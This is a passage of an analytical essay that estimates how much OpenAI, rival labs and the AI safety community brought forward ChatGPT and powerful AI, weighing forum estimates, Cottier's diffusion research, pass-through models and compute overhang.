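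Greenblatt still thought this was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because it helped make OpenAI take alignment more seriously. Nick Laing replied that if the grant had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race, it could have done much more harm than good. Greenblatt thought that making AI progress 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he expected the real speed-up to be far larger. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour, so he was surely right on those numbers. Laing said he would instinctively refuse the same trade at 0.1%, which is nearly four days over ten years, but that a decent argument could change his mind.

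In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with Patel published in January 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought that if OpenAI had never existed, some other company would probably be doing similar work with less interest in the risks. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose had been to gain a role in the company's early decisions.

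His overall verdict is unclear because the transcript is garbled at that point. It reads "I don't look back on that grant as one of the better grants", and then "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was about average, or he may have said that he *did* regard it as one of the better ones. The second reading would fit his next remark, "But certainly we've done a lot of things" that had not worked out. He gave no figure for how much the grant had sped up AI.

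Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a fuller one after three years, but does not seem to have published any. One forum commenter reported that Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had said that the grant led to positive changes but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally share. He said only that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is hard to show what difference any one board member makes.

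## Estimating how late ChatGPT would have come without OpenAI

Another way to estimate a lab's effect is to ask when someone else would have reached one of its milestones if the lab had never existed. This avoids converting money into time. For OpenAI, the usual choice of milestone is ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

### Three to seven years

Andrew Critch (2023), who had spent about twelve years working to reduce the risk of human extinction, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that the world was vilifying OpenAI too much. He thought OpenAI had done good by releasing useful but visibly fallible products, which let the public discuss AI in concrete terms.

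One commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* disagreed. They thought OpenAI was better than perhaps 90% of the companies that might have existed in its place, but not by enough to make up for "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline".

The commenter went on to explain that they had only been "eyeballing" how much later someone would have developed "ChatGPT-like capabilities", although that phrase sounds like a claim about powerful AI. They chose ChatGPT because they thought that was when the world took notice of AI. They thought building bigger language models would be an obvious thing to try once anything like ChatGPT existed, and doubted that a model as impressive as GPT-4 would then take another three years. They called 3 to 7 years "not a very confident number" and asked for better-informed estimates.

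The figure rests on two bets by OpenAI that the commenter thought few organisations could have made and even fewer would have: scaling up GPT-2 into GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and investing in RLHF. Dario Amodei, whose safety team at OpenAI did the scaling work, has since said that the whole reason for it was that the existing models weren't smart enough for RLHF. Without that team, OpenAI might not have made either bet.

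There is decent evidence that OpenAI's bet on scale was unusual. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the consensus was disappointment. Critics thought it absurd to train such a huge model for moderate gains on benchmarks. If many people in the field thought the experiment wasted money even after seeing the results, few of them would have funded it beforehand.

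The evidence on RLHF is weaker. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka argued that ChatGPT's success wasn't inevitable, because a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The correct gap is two and a half years, which helps his argument. But during that time OpenAI restricted what developers could build with its models, and Google chose not to release a chatbot it had, so someone else might have been able to make a popular rival even though none appeared.

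The commenter also seems to have underrated Google. In a footnote, they gave a 50% chance that Google would have a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024, and a 90% chance before 2025. But Google had announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and begun letting the public use it in March, two months before Critch's post. Perhaps the commenter didn't think Bard was good enough to count.

### Six months

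Another commenter in the same discussion agreed that OpenAI had probably sped up AI overall but thought that Google and others were "probably only ~6 months away from doing their own releases".

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said much the same at a conference in October 2025. He gave OpenAI credit for releasing a chatbot first, and said that Google would otherwise probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports. Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was close to launching, but the company did have the technology. It had trained a chatbot called Meena by January 2020, followed by LaMDA, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3.

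Google was unwilling to release its chatbot. Pichai said it still had a lot of problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. Without pressure from a rival, the company might have kept delaying the release over such problems for much longer than six months. The commenter who estimated 3 to 7 years noted that PaLM had probably been the most powerful language model in the world at some point, and that Google hadn't turned it into a product. But they didn't expect that to last, because they thought almost any company with such a useful technology would want to sell it.

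The two estimates can both be right because they describe different hypothetical scenarios. The six-month estimate keeps everything that had happened by late 2022, including GPT-3 and whatever Google had learned from it, and removes only OpenAI's releases after that. Google's chatbot then arrives in about May 2023. The estimate of 3 to 7 years removes OpenAI from the start, and something like ChatGPT arrives between November 2025 and November 2029. In most of that range, it would still not exist in December 2026.

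Both commenters could be right, but only if OpenAI's earlier research had brought Google's chatbot forward by two and a half to six and a half years. Neither commenter made a claim that specific, but there is some evidence to test it with.

### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

Ben Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, looked at how other organisations came to build models like GPT-3. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of this came from the GPT-3 paper, the excitement that followed it, or inside knowledge that reached the other labs before publication.

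The summary of his Rethink Priorities project, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, addresses a slightly different question. It considers how long anyone else would have taken to discover GPT-3 or scaling laws, which describe how predictably models improve as they grow, if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on them. He again guessed six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He thought that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3 but hadn't realised how useful one would be.

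Cottier also estimated when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3. He used three methods and took a weighted average:

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the average model would use as much computing power | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by a researcher who had trained large language models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

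The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months. He reported it as 11, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17, and said the interval should probably be wider.

More than two-thirds of those 11 months come from the first method, which Cottier considered too pessimistic. It estimates when a typical model would be as expensive as GPT-3, but people would have expected the most expensive model to reach that cost much earlier. Without that method, the average drops to about five months. The researcher in the third row said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards large models "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have". Cottier treated this as an off-hand comment and gave it little weight, but it bears on the question more directly than the trends do.

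All these figures are well short of two and a half years. Even the top of Cottier's interval for Google and DeepMind is a year and a half.

But Cottier removed much less than the first commenter did. His estimates take away GPT-3, or the papers about it, and keep the rest of OpenAI's work. That work includes GPT-2, which came out in 2019. NVIDIA based a larger model, Megatron, heavily on GPT-2, and Meta and the Israeli company AI21 Labs later used the Megatron code to train models comparable to GPT-3. The trend in computing power also comes from a world with OpenAI in it.

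OpenAI influenced even DeepMind's Gopher, the competing project that seems most independent of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the first RLHF project on language models at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who built Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted large models for alignment schemes that relied on communication in language, although GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind may therefore have been following ideas that Irving and others had developed at OpenAI, and not only reacting to GPT-3. If OpenAI had never existed, Irving might have taken those ideas to DeepMind sooner, or never had them.

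Meena is better evidence that Google would have built a good chatbot without OpenAI. By Cottier's figures, Google trained Meena with more than a third as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Meena came out four months earlier. Google researchers had also invented the transformer. Since Google had already trained a chatbot on that scale, it seems unlikely to have needed until 2029 to make a good one.

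### How quickly rivals caught up

We can also look at how long rivals took to match OpenAI in practice:

| OpenAI's advance | Rival system | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | about 2 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's Bard, test version in February 2023 | 10 weeks |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | 15 weeks |
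| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The last row is about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed o1 without giving details of its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and let anyone download it.

Most of these gaps are shorter than a year, but their length depends on which dates we compare. DeepMind had finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner, so the gap between the two finished models was probably nearer a year. DeepMind then held its own paper back by about nine months and published it in December 2021, so the publication dates alone make DeepMind look 19 months behind.

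The ten-week gap between ChatGPT and Bard understates how far behind Google was. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported the 6 February launch of a test version, which ordinary users couldn't yet try. Pichai soon asked his staff for help with it, in a memo described in CMSWire's *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo*. The gap to Bard's public release in March was 16 weeks, and even then Bard was widely considered worse than ChatGPT. Still, Google could only have moved so fast because it had most of the technology ready, which supports the estimate of six months.

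Claude's release soon after ChatGPT is little help in estimating how late ChatGPT would have come without OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI only two years earlier, and some of them had built GPT-3, so Anthropic in its present form wouldn't have existed without OpenAI. Claude's quick arrival shows only that another lab could have released a similar chatbot if OpenAI had existed but held ChatGPT back. Anthropic already had a version of Claude in 2022 that it chose not to release.

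The two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate attempt to replicate it, are weaker evidence for a long delay than they seem, because Meta wasn't building the model for most of that time. Cottier found that the project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. Meta may have been slow to see the value of such a model, or it may have had little reason to copy one that OpenAI was already selling access to. EleutherAI, a smaller, independent collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3, but it couldn't get enough computing power and hadn't succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

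### Why catching up is easier than going first

These gaps show how long the others took to copy an advance, not how long they would have taken to make it without an example to follow.

Suppose Google needs seven months to build a model like GPT-3 once its managers decide to. If they decide on the day GPT-3 comes out, Google will be seven months behind. If they would have decided three years later without GPT-3, then OpenAI brought Google's model forward by three years, but the gap we observe is still seven months. The gap would also have been seven months if they had been about to decide anyway.

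So the gap is usually a poor guide to what a lab changed. It will often be too short, because it leaves out the time rivals would have spent doubting whether the idea was worth trying. For GPT-3, this doubt seems to have been the main obstacle at the richest labs. In a passage that Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, says that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field needed better ideas. Once the GPT-3 paper showed that a model would improve at many practical tasks if you simply trained a bigger one, he would have known exactly how to use the computer, and would then have asked for more.

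The GPT-3 paper alone didn't convince everyone. According to Cottier, excitement about the model surged only after people with access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. He ranked this publicity as the biggest factor in helping other developers build similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools. He was much less sure that it changed decisions at the leading labs.

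Followers also save money. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and had a core team of 25. Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B, with a team of 11. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, but Meta could also use published methods and other people's code. An organisation that built the first such model in 2022 would have had the newer chips, but fewer published methods and less code to draw on.

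Rivals had less to copy from o1, because OpenAI kept most of the method to itself. But they knew that a model could get much better by reasoning for longer, and that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to do this. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek was already working on something similar. If it was, the four months would be a fair measure of how far ahead OpenAI was.

Some factors make the gaps overstate the delay, however. DeepMind and Google held back models they had already built, so their public releases make them look further behind than they were. OpenAI's lead may also have discouraged others from trying. Once developers could rent GPT-3, some companies that might have trained their own model had less reason to do so. Without OpenAI, one of them might have gone first.

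The estimate also depends on whether the milestone is a working chatbot or one that the public can use. Another commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* suggested that without OpenAI, DeepMind might have carried on "quietly and slowly towards AGI" and come to understand the danger before there was much hype. DeepMind might then have had a chatbot many years before the public did. The estimate of 3 to 7 years is about capabilities, so a private chatbot would count, but it wouldn't draw the world's attention to AI, which was the earlier commenter's reason for choosing ChatGPT as the milestone.

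### Could it have taken seven years?

Adding the separate pieces gives a delay of roughly one to two years, which is below the commenter's range. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought rival work forward by six months, and the top of his interval is 18 months. Without pressure from OpenAI's releases, Google might have needed another six months to launch a product.

A three-year delay would require GPT-2 and RLHF to account for at least another year between them, which is quite possible. GPT-3 and Megatron scaled up GPT-2, and RLHF could have taken several more years to catch on, although training by imitation might have been good enough for a first chatbot. The delays wouldn't fully add up, though, because one lab could have worked on larger models while another worked on training them to follow instructions.

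A seven-year delay is much harder to defend, mainly because computing kept getting cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in 2020, and that the equivalent run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million two years later. Even if the cost had fallen far more slowly without OpenAI, halving only every two years, a model like GPT-3 would have cost about $1.8 million to train by November 2025 and about $450,000 by November 2029.

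A seven-year delay would require every company, university and government lab in the world to pass up an experiment that eventually cost less than half a million dollars, even though Google had published the transformer in 2017 and trained Meena in 2020. That figure leaves out costs other than the final training run, and ChatGPT used a better model than GPT-3. The commenter would also reply that progress depends more on new insights than on cheap computing, so a low price wouldn't help if nobody thought to try. But the insight here was that bigger models work better, and according to the researcher Cottier quotes, other groups were already training larger language models every few months and seeing them improve. Not all of them realised that size was the main reason, though it is hard to believe they would have kept missing it until the end of the decade.

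A delay of one to three years fits this evidence better. The delay would have been closer to one year if Google had turned its work on Meena and LaMDA into a product fairly soon, and closer to three if Google had stayed cautious and nobody else had combined scale with human feedback for some time.

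## From an earlier product to earlier powerful AI

Even if OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by years, something else, such as the cost of computing power, might have held powerful AI back until the same date anyway. The fraction of a milestone's speed-up that carries over to powerful AI is the pass-through:

speed-up of powerful AI = pass-through × speed-up of the milestone

If OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by five years, it brought powerful AI forward by five years at a pass-through of 1, two years at 0.4, and not at all at 0. The pass-through could also be above 1, if an early product sets off a speed-up that keeps growing, or below 0, if it provokes regulation that slows the field down. So people who agree about when ChatGPT would have come without OpenAI can still disagree by years about how much OpenAI sped up powerful AI.

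### Two extreme models

The commenter who guessed that OpenAI had brought ChatGPT forward by 3 to 7 years thought their judgement of the company depended mostly on this question. In the discussion of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, they described two deliberately oversimplified worlds.

In the first, powerful AI arrives as soon as computing power is cheap enough, and the price falls at a steady rate whatever the labs do. An early chatbot then has no effect on the date, so the pass-through is 0. The commenter thought OpenAI's work on capabilities would be purely good in this world, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave researchers real systems to examine and gave everyone else some warning, without making powerful AI arrive sooner.

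In the second world, the price of computing does not matter, and powerful AI depends on a series of steps that researchers take roughly in order. The commenter's examples included the transformer, RLHF and the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If OpenAI took one of these steps five years early, the field could start on the next one five years early, and powerful AI would arrive sooner by the same amount. The commenter added that OpenAI would deserve no credit for alerting the world in this case, because the world would have noticed when someone else eventually took the step.

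They called both models fake, because a better algorithm can make up for less computing power and vice versa, but thought the second was closer to the real world.

An intermediate pass-through is easy to get if powerful AI needs both research insights and cheap computing. Suppose that without OpenAI, researchers would have all the necessary insights in 2035 and computing would be cheap enough in 2033, so powerful AI would arrive in 2035. If OpenAI brings the insights forward to 2030, powerful AI still has to wait for cheap computing until 2033, so a five-year speed-up in insights brings it forward by only two years. That whole gain comes from the first two years of the speed-up. A lab that brought the insights forward by only six months would also bring powerful AI forward by six months, so a pass-through that is right for a large speed-up can be much too low for a small one.

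The second model also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps must come in order. If researchers could take them in any order, and someone would have scaled up language models by 2028 anyway, the field would know the same things by 2035 with or without OpenAI. An early discovery brings powerful AI closer only if it helps people make the next discovery or attracts money and talent that help them make it. GPT-3 probably did both, because it gave researchers a reason to want bigger computers and companies something to sell.

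### What the growth of chips and algorithms can settle

Evidence on the mix of computing power and insight has improved since the commenters wrote in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could match a year-old model with a sixth of the computing power. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

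Together these give a 15-fold annual increase in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Since the two rates multiply, we can compare their contributions using logarithms:

share from algorithms = ln 6 / ln 15 = 1.79 / 2.71 = 66%

Chip sales are only a rough guide to the computing power used to train a model, because companies also use chips to serve customers. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Aldred cited in 2023, the share from algorithms falls to 56%.

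Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also said that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Overestimating a model's training compute leads to underestimating the efficiency of its algorithms, so the share of progress from algorithms may be higher than these calculations suggest.

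This rules out the first model, in which only the price of computing matters. It doesn't establish the second, because finding better algorithms takes computing power too. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the most informative tests of a new idea can require a lot of computing power. If a shortage of chips limits how many of these tests researchers can run, it also limits how fast algorithms improve, and having one insight early may save little time.

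Chips can't be the only limit on research, however. In a thought experiment from a forum discussion, a company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If chips were the only limit, the aliens would keep up with OpenAI, but they almost certainly wouldn't, because they would take too long to write the code for their experiments.

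We also can't tell from an average growth rate what the sixfold gain consists of. Many small improvements that several labs would have found in any order would suggest a low pass-through, while a few big steps that made the rest possible would suggest a high one.

An early product can also affect the supply of chips. In the commenter's first model, computing only gets cheaper, but companies can also buy more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, much faster than it has grown since. ChatGPT presumably caused some of that surge, although nobody knows how much. In that case, it could have brought powerful AI forward even if computing power was the only obstacle.

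### Karnofsky and his critic

The fullest argument about how much an earlier product brings forward powerful AI took place in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). Karnofsky argued that a careful lab could do a lot of good without speeding AI up much, simply by not releasing anything more advanced than other labs already had. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

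A commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. Karnofsky replied that it was "a big leap" from a product coming out some months early to powerful AI arriving early by the same amount. He thought other technological breakthroughs made this fairly clear. He gave no example, but if Apple had released the first iPhone three months earlier, today's phones would hardly be three months more advanced.

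The critic agreed that the two figures needn't match, but thought that releasing a product N months early would bring powerful AI forward by *at least* N months, because the effects compound. Investment, talent and demand for computing power all arrive sooner, and better AI helps people build the next AI. The critic also thought ChatGPT was a poor fit for comparisons with ordinary products, since it had clearly changed the whole industry.

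After Anthropic released Claude 3, simeon_c, who may be the same person, made much the same argument in *All of simeon_c's Comments + Replies*. He guessed that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months, and that a few months gained now would grow into a larger gain by the time AGI arrived. He expected each release to speed up development by attracting investment and making people realise that AI is unlike other technologies.

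In his answer to the critic, Karnofsky first assumed that OpenAI had held back only ChatGPT, and had still developed the same technology at the same time and released GPT-4 on the same date. He argued that research and scaling would then have continued. A great deal of money and many people did enter the field after ChatGPT, but he thought the companies already active mattered far more and could easily have afforded to work at close to full speed during the few months before GPT-4.

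GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and could have earned just as much, if ChatGPT had not come first. How much ChatGPT's release date mattered depends on what drives investment. If money and talent arrive as fast as they can once the hype begins, starting the hype earlier has a lasting effect. If investment depends on how good the best visible AI is, GPT-4 would have attracted the money anyway, and the release date made little difference. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was in between. He noted that other products, such as the image generator Midjourney, had also attracted investors.

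He pointed out that if ChatGPT had not come out when it did, policymakers would also have noticed AI later. He suspected that the time since the hype began determines progress on regulation more than it determines progress on research. If so, anyone hopeful that regulation will slow AI would have reason to subtract something from the estimate of how much ChatGPT sped AI up.

His last argument was that three months is an upper limit on the speedup. The releases and demonstrations that attract money and talent were almost certain to happen at some point before powerful AI. If they all happen three months sooner, it is hard to see how powerful AI could come more than three months sooner, provided they have time to take effect either way.

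He seems to be right about the ceiling, even if the effects compound. Suppose the field makes one unit of progress a month until the world wakes up to AI, and two units a month from then on. If the world wakes up three months early, the field gains three extra units. At the new pace, those would have taken a month and a half, so powerful AI arrives a month and a half early. For a shift of a few months, the general rule is roughly:

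pass-through = 1 − (pace just before the wake-up / pace when powerful AI arrives)

If the field is moving ten times as fast by the end, the pass-through is 0.9, so a product that arrives three months earlier brings powerful AI 2.7 months earlier. A larger speedup moves the pass-through closer to 1 but never above it. If Karnofsky was right that the established companies were already going almost as fast as they could, the wake-up barely raised the pace, and the pass-through would be close to 0.

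The rule assumes that the field speeds up in the same way whenever the wake-up comes. The critic could still be right if an early release makes companies race harder for years than they otherwise would have. The critic seems to have had this partly in mind, having also argued that each new product pressures rivals to respond. But then the gain depends on how much competition intensifies, so it could be larger or smaller than N months, and there is no reason to treat N as a minimum.

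But Karnofsky made his case easier by narrowing the question. The critic's estimate assumed that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out early, while Karnofsky kept GPT-4's date fixed. If competition brought GPT-4 forward too, he can't assume it would have attracted the same money on the same date without that competition. His ceiling still applies to the critic's claim, but his argument about GPT-4 mostly doesn't.

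He also thought the answer had changed over time. In mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration, but by 2023, with ChatGPT already out, he thought another competitive lab would add much less, although he remained ambivalent. This makes sense if most of the effect comes from first drawing the world's attention to AI, which can only happen once.

### How a delay shrinks

While one part of AI development is held up, other parts keep improving. The resulting overhang of unused potential lets the field catch up quickly once the obstacle is gone.

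For example, training a model equivalent to GPT-3 cost only about a seventh as much two years later. If nobody had thought of building one until 2022, the first lab to try could have bought about seven times as much computing power for the same money. It could have skipped GPT-3 and started with a better model, making up part of the two-year delay.

A speed-up shrinks in the same way, because the world without the early start catches up. Christiano told Patel that half or two-thirds of a one-year delay would later disappear, which implies a pass-through of a third to a half. At that rate, a five-year speed-up would shrink to 20 to 30 months. But his estimate was for a one-year delay starting in 2023, and the fraction could be quite different for a longer delay or an earlier period.

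*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* quotes, in a footnote, a related comment by Carl Shulman, whose thinking Karnofsky relied on heavily. Shulman noted that effective computing power was growing at least fourfold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could build something equally dangerous within one to two years (two at fourfold growth, about one at 15-fold). He was explaining why even strict regulation causes only a limited delay, but the same arithmetic limits speed-ups. Even if a lab multiplied the whole field's effective computing power by 16, it would bring powerful AI forward by only a year or two if the growth rate stayed the same.

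The overhang argument is weaker for the years after ChatGPT. Before 2020, chips were improving for many reasons besides language models, so a lab that started late could still have used the better chips. Much of the later growth in computing power came from companies buying chips specifically for AI. Without a successful AI product, they would have bought fewer, and a late lab would have had less unused computing power to help it catch up.

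Some opponents of slowing AI down also argue that overhang makes a delay dangerous. A misaligned AI that appeared after the delay would have more computing power and better algorithms available, and could take over more easily. This might be a good reason to oppose a delay, but it doesn't affect how long the delay would be.

### Whether early language models started the useful work sooner

In reply to the commenter who had guessed 3 to 7 years, another participant suggested that most alignment research done before anyone understood large language models would have been a dead end. If so, OpenAI used up years in which researchers would not have achieved much anyway. This argument can be mistaken for a claim of low pass-through, but it concerns the value of the lost time and leaves the number of months unchanged.

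They gave several reasons. Earlier writers had assumed that an advanced AI would have to be an agent pursuing goals, and had not considered systems that mainly imitate or simulate. They had also expected it to work more like a computer program than a human mind, whereas neural networks increasingly seemed to resemble the brain in some ways. And by studying how language models work internally, researchers could get something like experimental data, where previously they had only theory.

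The first commenter restated this in terms of "preparation time", which starts when researchers can make real technical progress on alignment and ends when powerful AI arrives. Language models may have brought both dates forward. The other participant said this was exactly what they meant.

The change in preparation time then follows from the pass-through:

extra preparation time = (1 − pass-through) × speed-up of language models

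For language models that arrive five years early, this gives:

| Pass-through | Powerful AI comes sooner by | Extra preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | none |
| 0.4 | 2 years | 3 years |
| 0 | 5 × 0 = 0 years | 5 years |

The first commenter guessed that language models come a fairly predictable time before powerful AI, because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. That implies a pass-through close to 1, so OpenAI would not have changed preparation time. People would still have lost the years by which powerful AI came sooner, and the commenter had also counted those as extra years of life for everyone.

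The claim that earlier research was mostly useless is too strong. Christiano's group published its first result on RLHF in 2017, three years before GPT-3, and labs later used the technique to train their chatbots. Researchers could also have spent extra years recruiting colleagues or working on regulation, neither of which requires a language model. But the more ambitious methods Christiano hoped would follow, such as debate, mostly didn't work well even on GPT-3. Several more years of research on them would probably have achieved little without better language models.

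## Estimates for the safety community as a whole

The largest estimates cover everything that people worried about AI did, from Yudkowsky's early warnings to the founding of Anthropic. Most of them come from the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, in which Habryka wrote, without giving a number, that the community had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

He gave his reasons in a message he had first written in October 2022. He thought people concerned about the risks had been responsible for a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI, and that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to excite more people about AGI and make them want to race towards it.

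The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the claim in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). He praised the movements' influence as "truly remarkable" but didn't estimate the length of any speedup either.

### The figures in the Lightcone thread

A commenter asked Habryka how large "quite large" was. After hearing part of a conversation at an event, they had the impression that he meant more than a decade, and not 6 to 48 months, but they weren't sure they had understood him. Others then joined in, and the thread ended up with these figures:

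| Speed-up | Whose view it was |
|---|---|
| More than a decade | What the first commenter thought Habryka might believe |
| Less than 48 months | The first commenter's own view, even if the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start |
| 3% chance of more than a decade | Evidently Habryka, answering the question put to him |
| About five years in expectation | Another commenter, who was "very angry about what happened" |
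| 10 to 40 years | What someone who had helped revive LessWrong thought people believed |

Nobody in the thread argued that the safety community had brought powerful AI forward by more than ten years. The two figures higher than that were one person's impression of what other people thought. Habryka said that a decade in expectation "seems quite extreme", and the person who had expected to hear 10 to 40 years was surprised that the actual estimates were so low.

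Habryka's 3% is hard to compare with the other commenter's five years, because one is the chance of an extreme outcome and the other is an average. We can convert between them by assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose the speed-up can't be negative and longer ones become steadily less likely, following an exponential distribution with mean m. Then:

chance of more than ten years = e^(−10/m)

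If the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade is 3%, the mean speed-up is about 2.9 years. If the mean is five years, that chance is 14%. On this model, Habryka's view was closer to the first commenter's estimate of 6 to 48 months than to the decade the commenter had feared he meant.

If the estimate followed a bell curve, Habryka could have agreed with the angry commenter without inconsistency, because a curve centred on five years with a standard deviation of 2.7 years also has a 3% chance of exceeding ten. Neither gave enough detail to tell whether they did agree.

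Habryka also said he didn't think AGI happening soon was "particularly overdetermined". An event is overdetermined if several causes would each have been enough to bring it about. If many independent groups had been about to build AGI anyway, removing one community would hardly change the date. Habryka thought the date depended quite a lot on the details, so the speed-up could have been years.

Nobody seems to have published a newer figure for the whole community between 2024 and late 2026. When LessWrong users reviewed *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* about two years later, a member of the Lightcone team described the offices as an investment in "an ecosystem we later came to regret investing in". That suggests the team still thought the harm was serious, but the remark doesn't include an updated estimate in months or years.

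### From the community to the labs and their chips

The first commenter tried to reconstruct how the community could have had such a large effect, and came up with four steps:

1. People working on alignment helped companies such as DeepMind to start early.
2. These companies set out to build AGI, while others were solving narrow tasks for small commercial gains.
3. Their ambition made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general-purpose models, which might otherwise have looked like chasing science fiction.
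4. That spending brought forward the demand for better algorithms and chips.

The founders' own accounts are good evidence that the community influenced the founding of the labs. But another commenter listed seven researchers who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong, including Sutskever, Hassabis, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The commenter is surely right, so the community can't take credit or blame for deep learning itself.

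The list shows that the talent would have been there, but not that the labs would have existed, because a lab also needs someone willing to pay for a project that most experts think is hopeless. Without the introduction to DeepMind's first funder, Hassabis might have found another one a year later, or spent the early 2010s doing similar research at a university with much less money.

Very few experts took AGI seriously at the time. According to one forum commenter, when a LessWrong writer interviewed AI experts about 15 years ago, only Jürgen Schmidhuber agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI was likely within our lifetimes, and around a dozen others did not. The same commenter knew of only two people, Legg and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had foreseen the current pace of progress decades ahead. Moravec made his forecasts independently of LessWrong, so such foresight wasn't exclusive to the safety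 community.

Habryka believed that having this vision made people better at the work, and that someone whose mind is constantly on AGI will advance it considerably more than the average AI researcher does. He thought it somewhat less likely that the explanation was effective altruism and alignment attracting people who are unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas.

The choice between these explanations matters less than it seems, because a community that only attracted able people could still have sped up AI by moving them into the field from somewhere else. One commenter suggested that, without the community, machine-learning engineers would be working on getting people to click on things. The effect would be small only if the same people would have worked on general-purpose AI anyway, and it is hard to believe that everyone who joined early, when the subject was unfashionable, would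 have done so.

The community probably made the most difference through large training runs, above all GPT-3. But Google's work on Meena suggests that a company without OpenAI's beliefs might also consider spending millions of dollars on a language model. The evidence on ChatGPT pointed to a delay of one to three years if OpenAI had never existed. Removing DeepMind and Anthropic as well would presumably make the delay longer, though the labs' effects overlap too much to be added together.

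The argument about chips was weak when the commenter made it in March 2023. Until ChatGPT, video games and other large industries paid for most of the progress in graphics chips, which happen to suit neural networks. The commenter thought that a 2023 without the safety community would still have had a consumer graphics card like Nvidia's RTX 4090, though probably with fewer tensor cores, the circuits designed for neural network arithmetic. If the community brought forward the surge in AI chips that followed ChatGPT, most of that effect was still to come.

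### A ten-year head start

The first commenter accepted that all this had brought AGI somewhat closer, but couldn't see how it added up to a decade. They thought the community had moved up the start of serious work on AGI much more than its completion.

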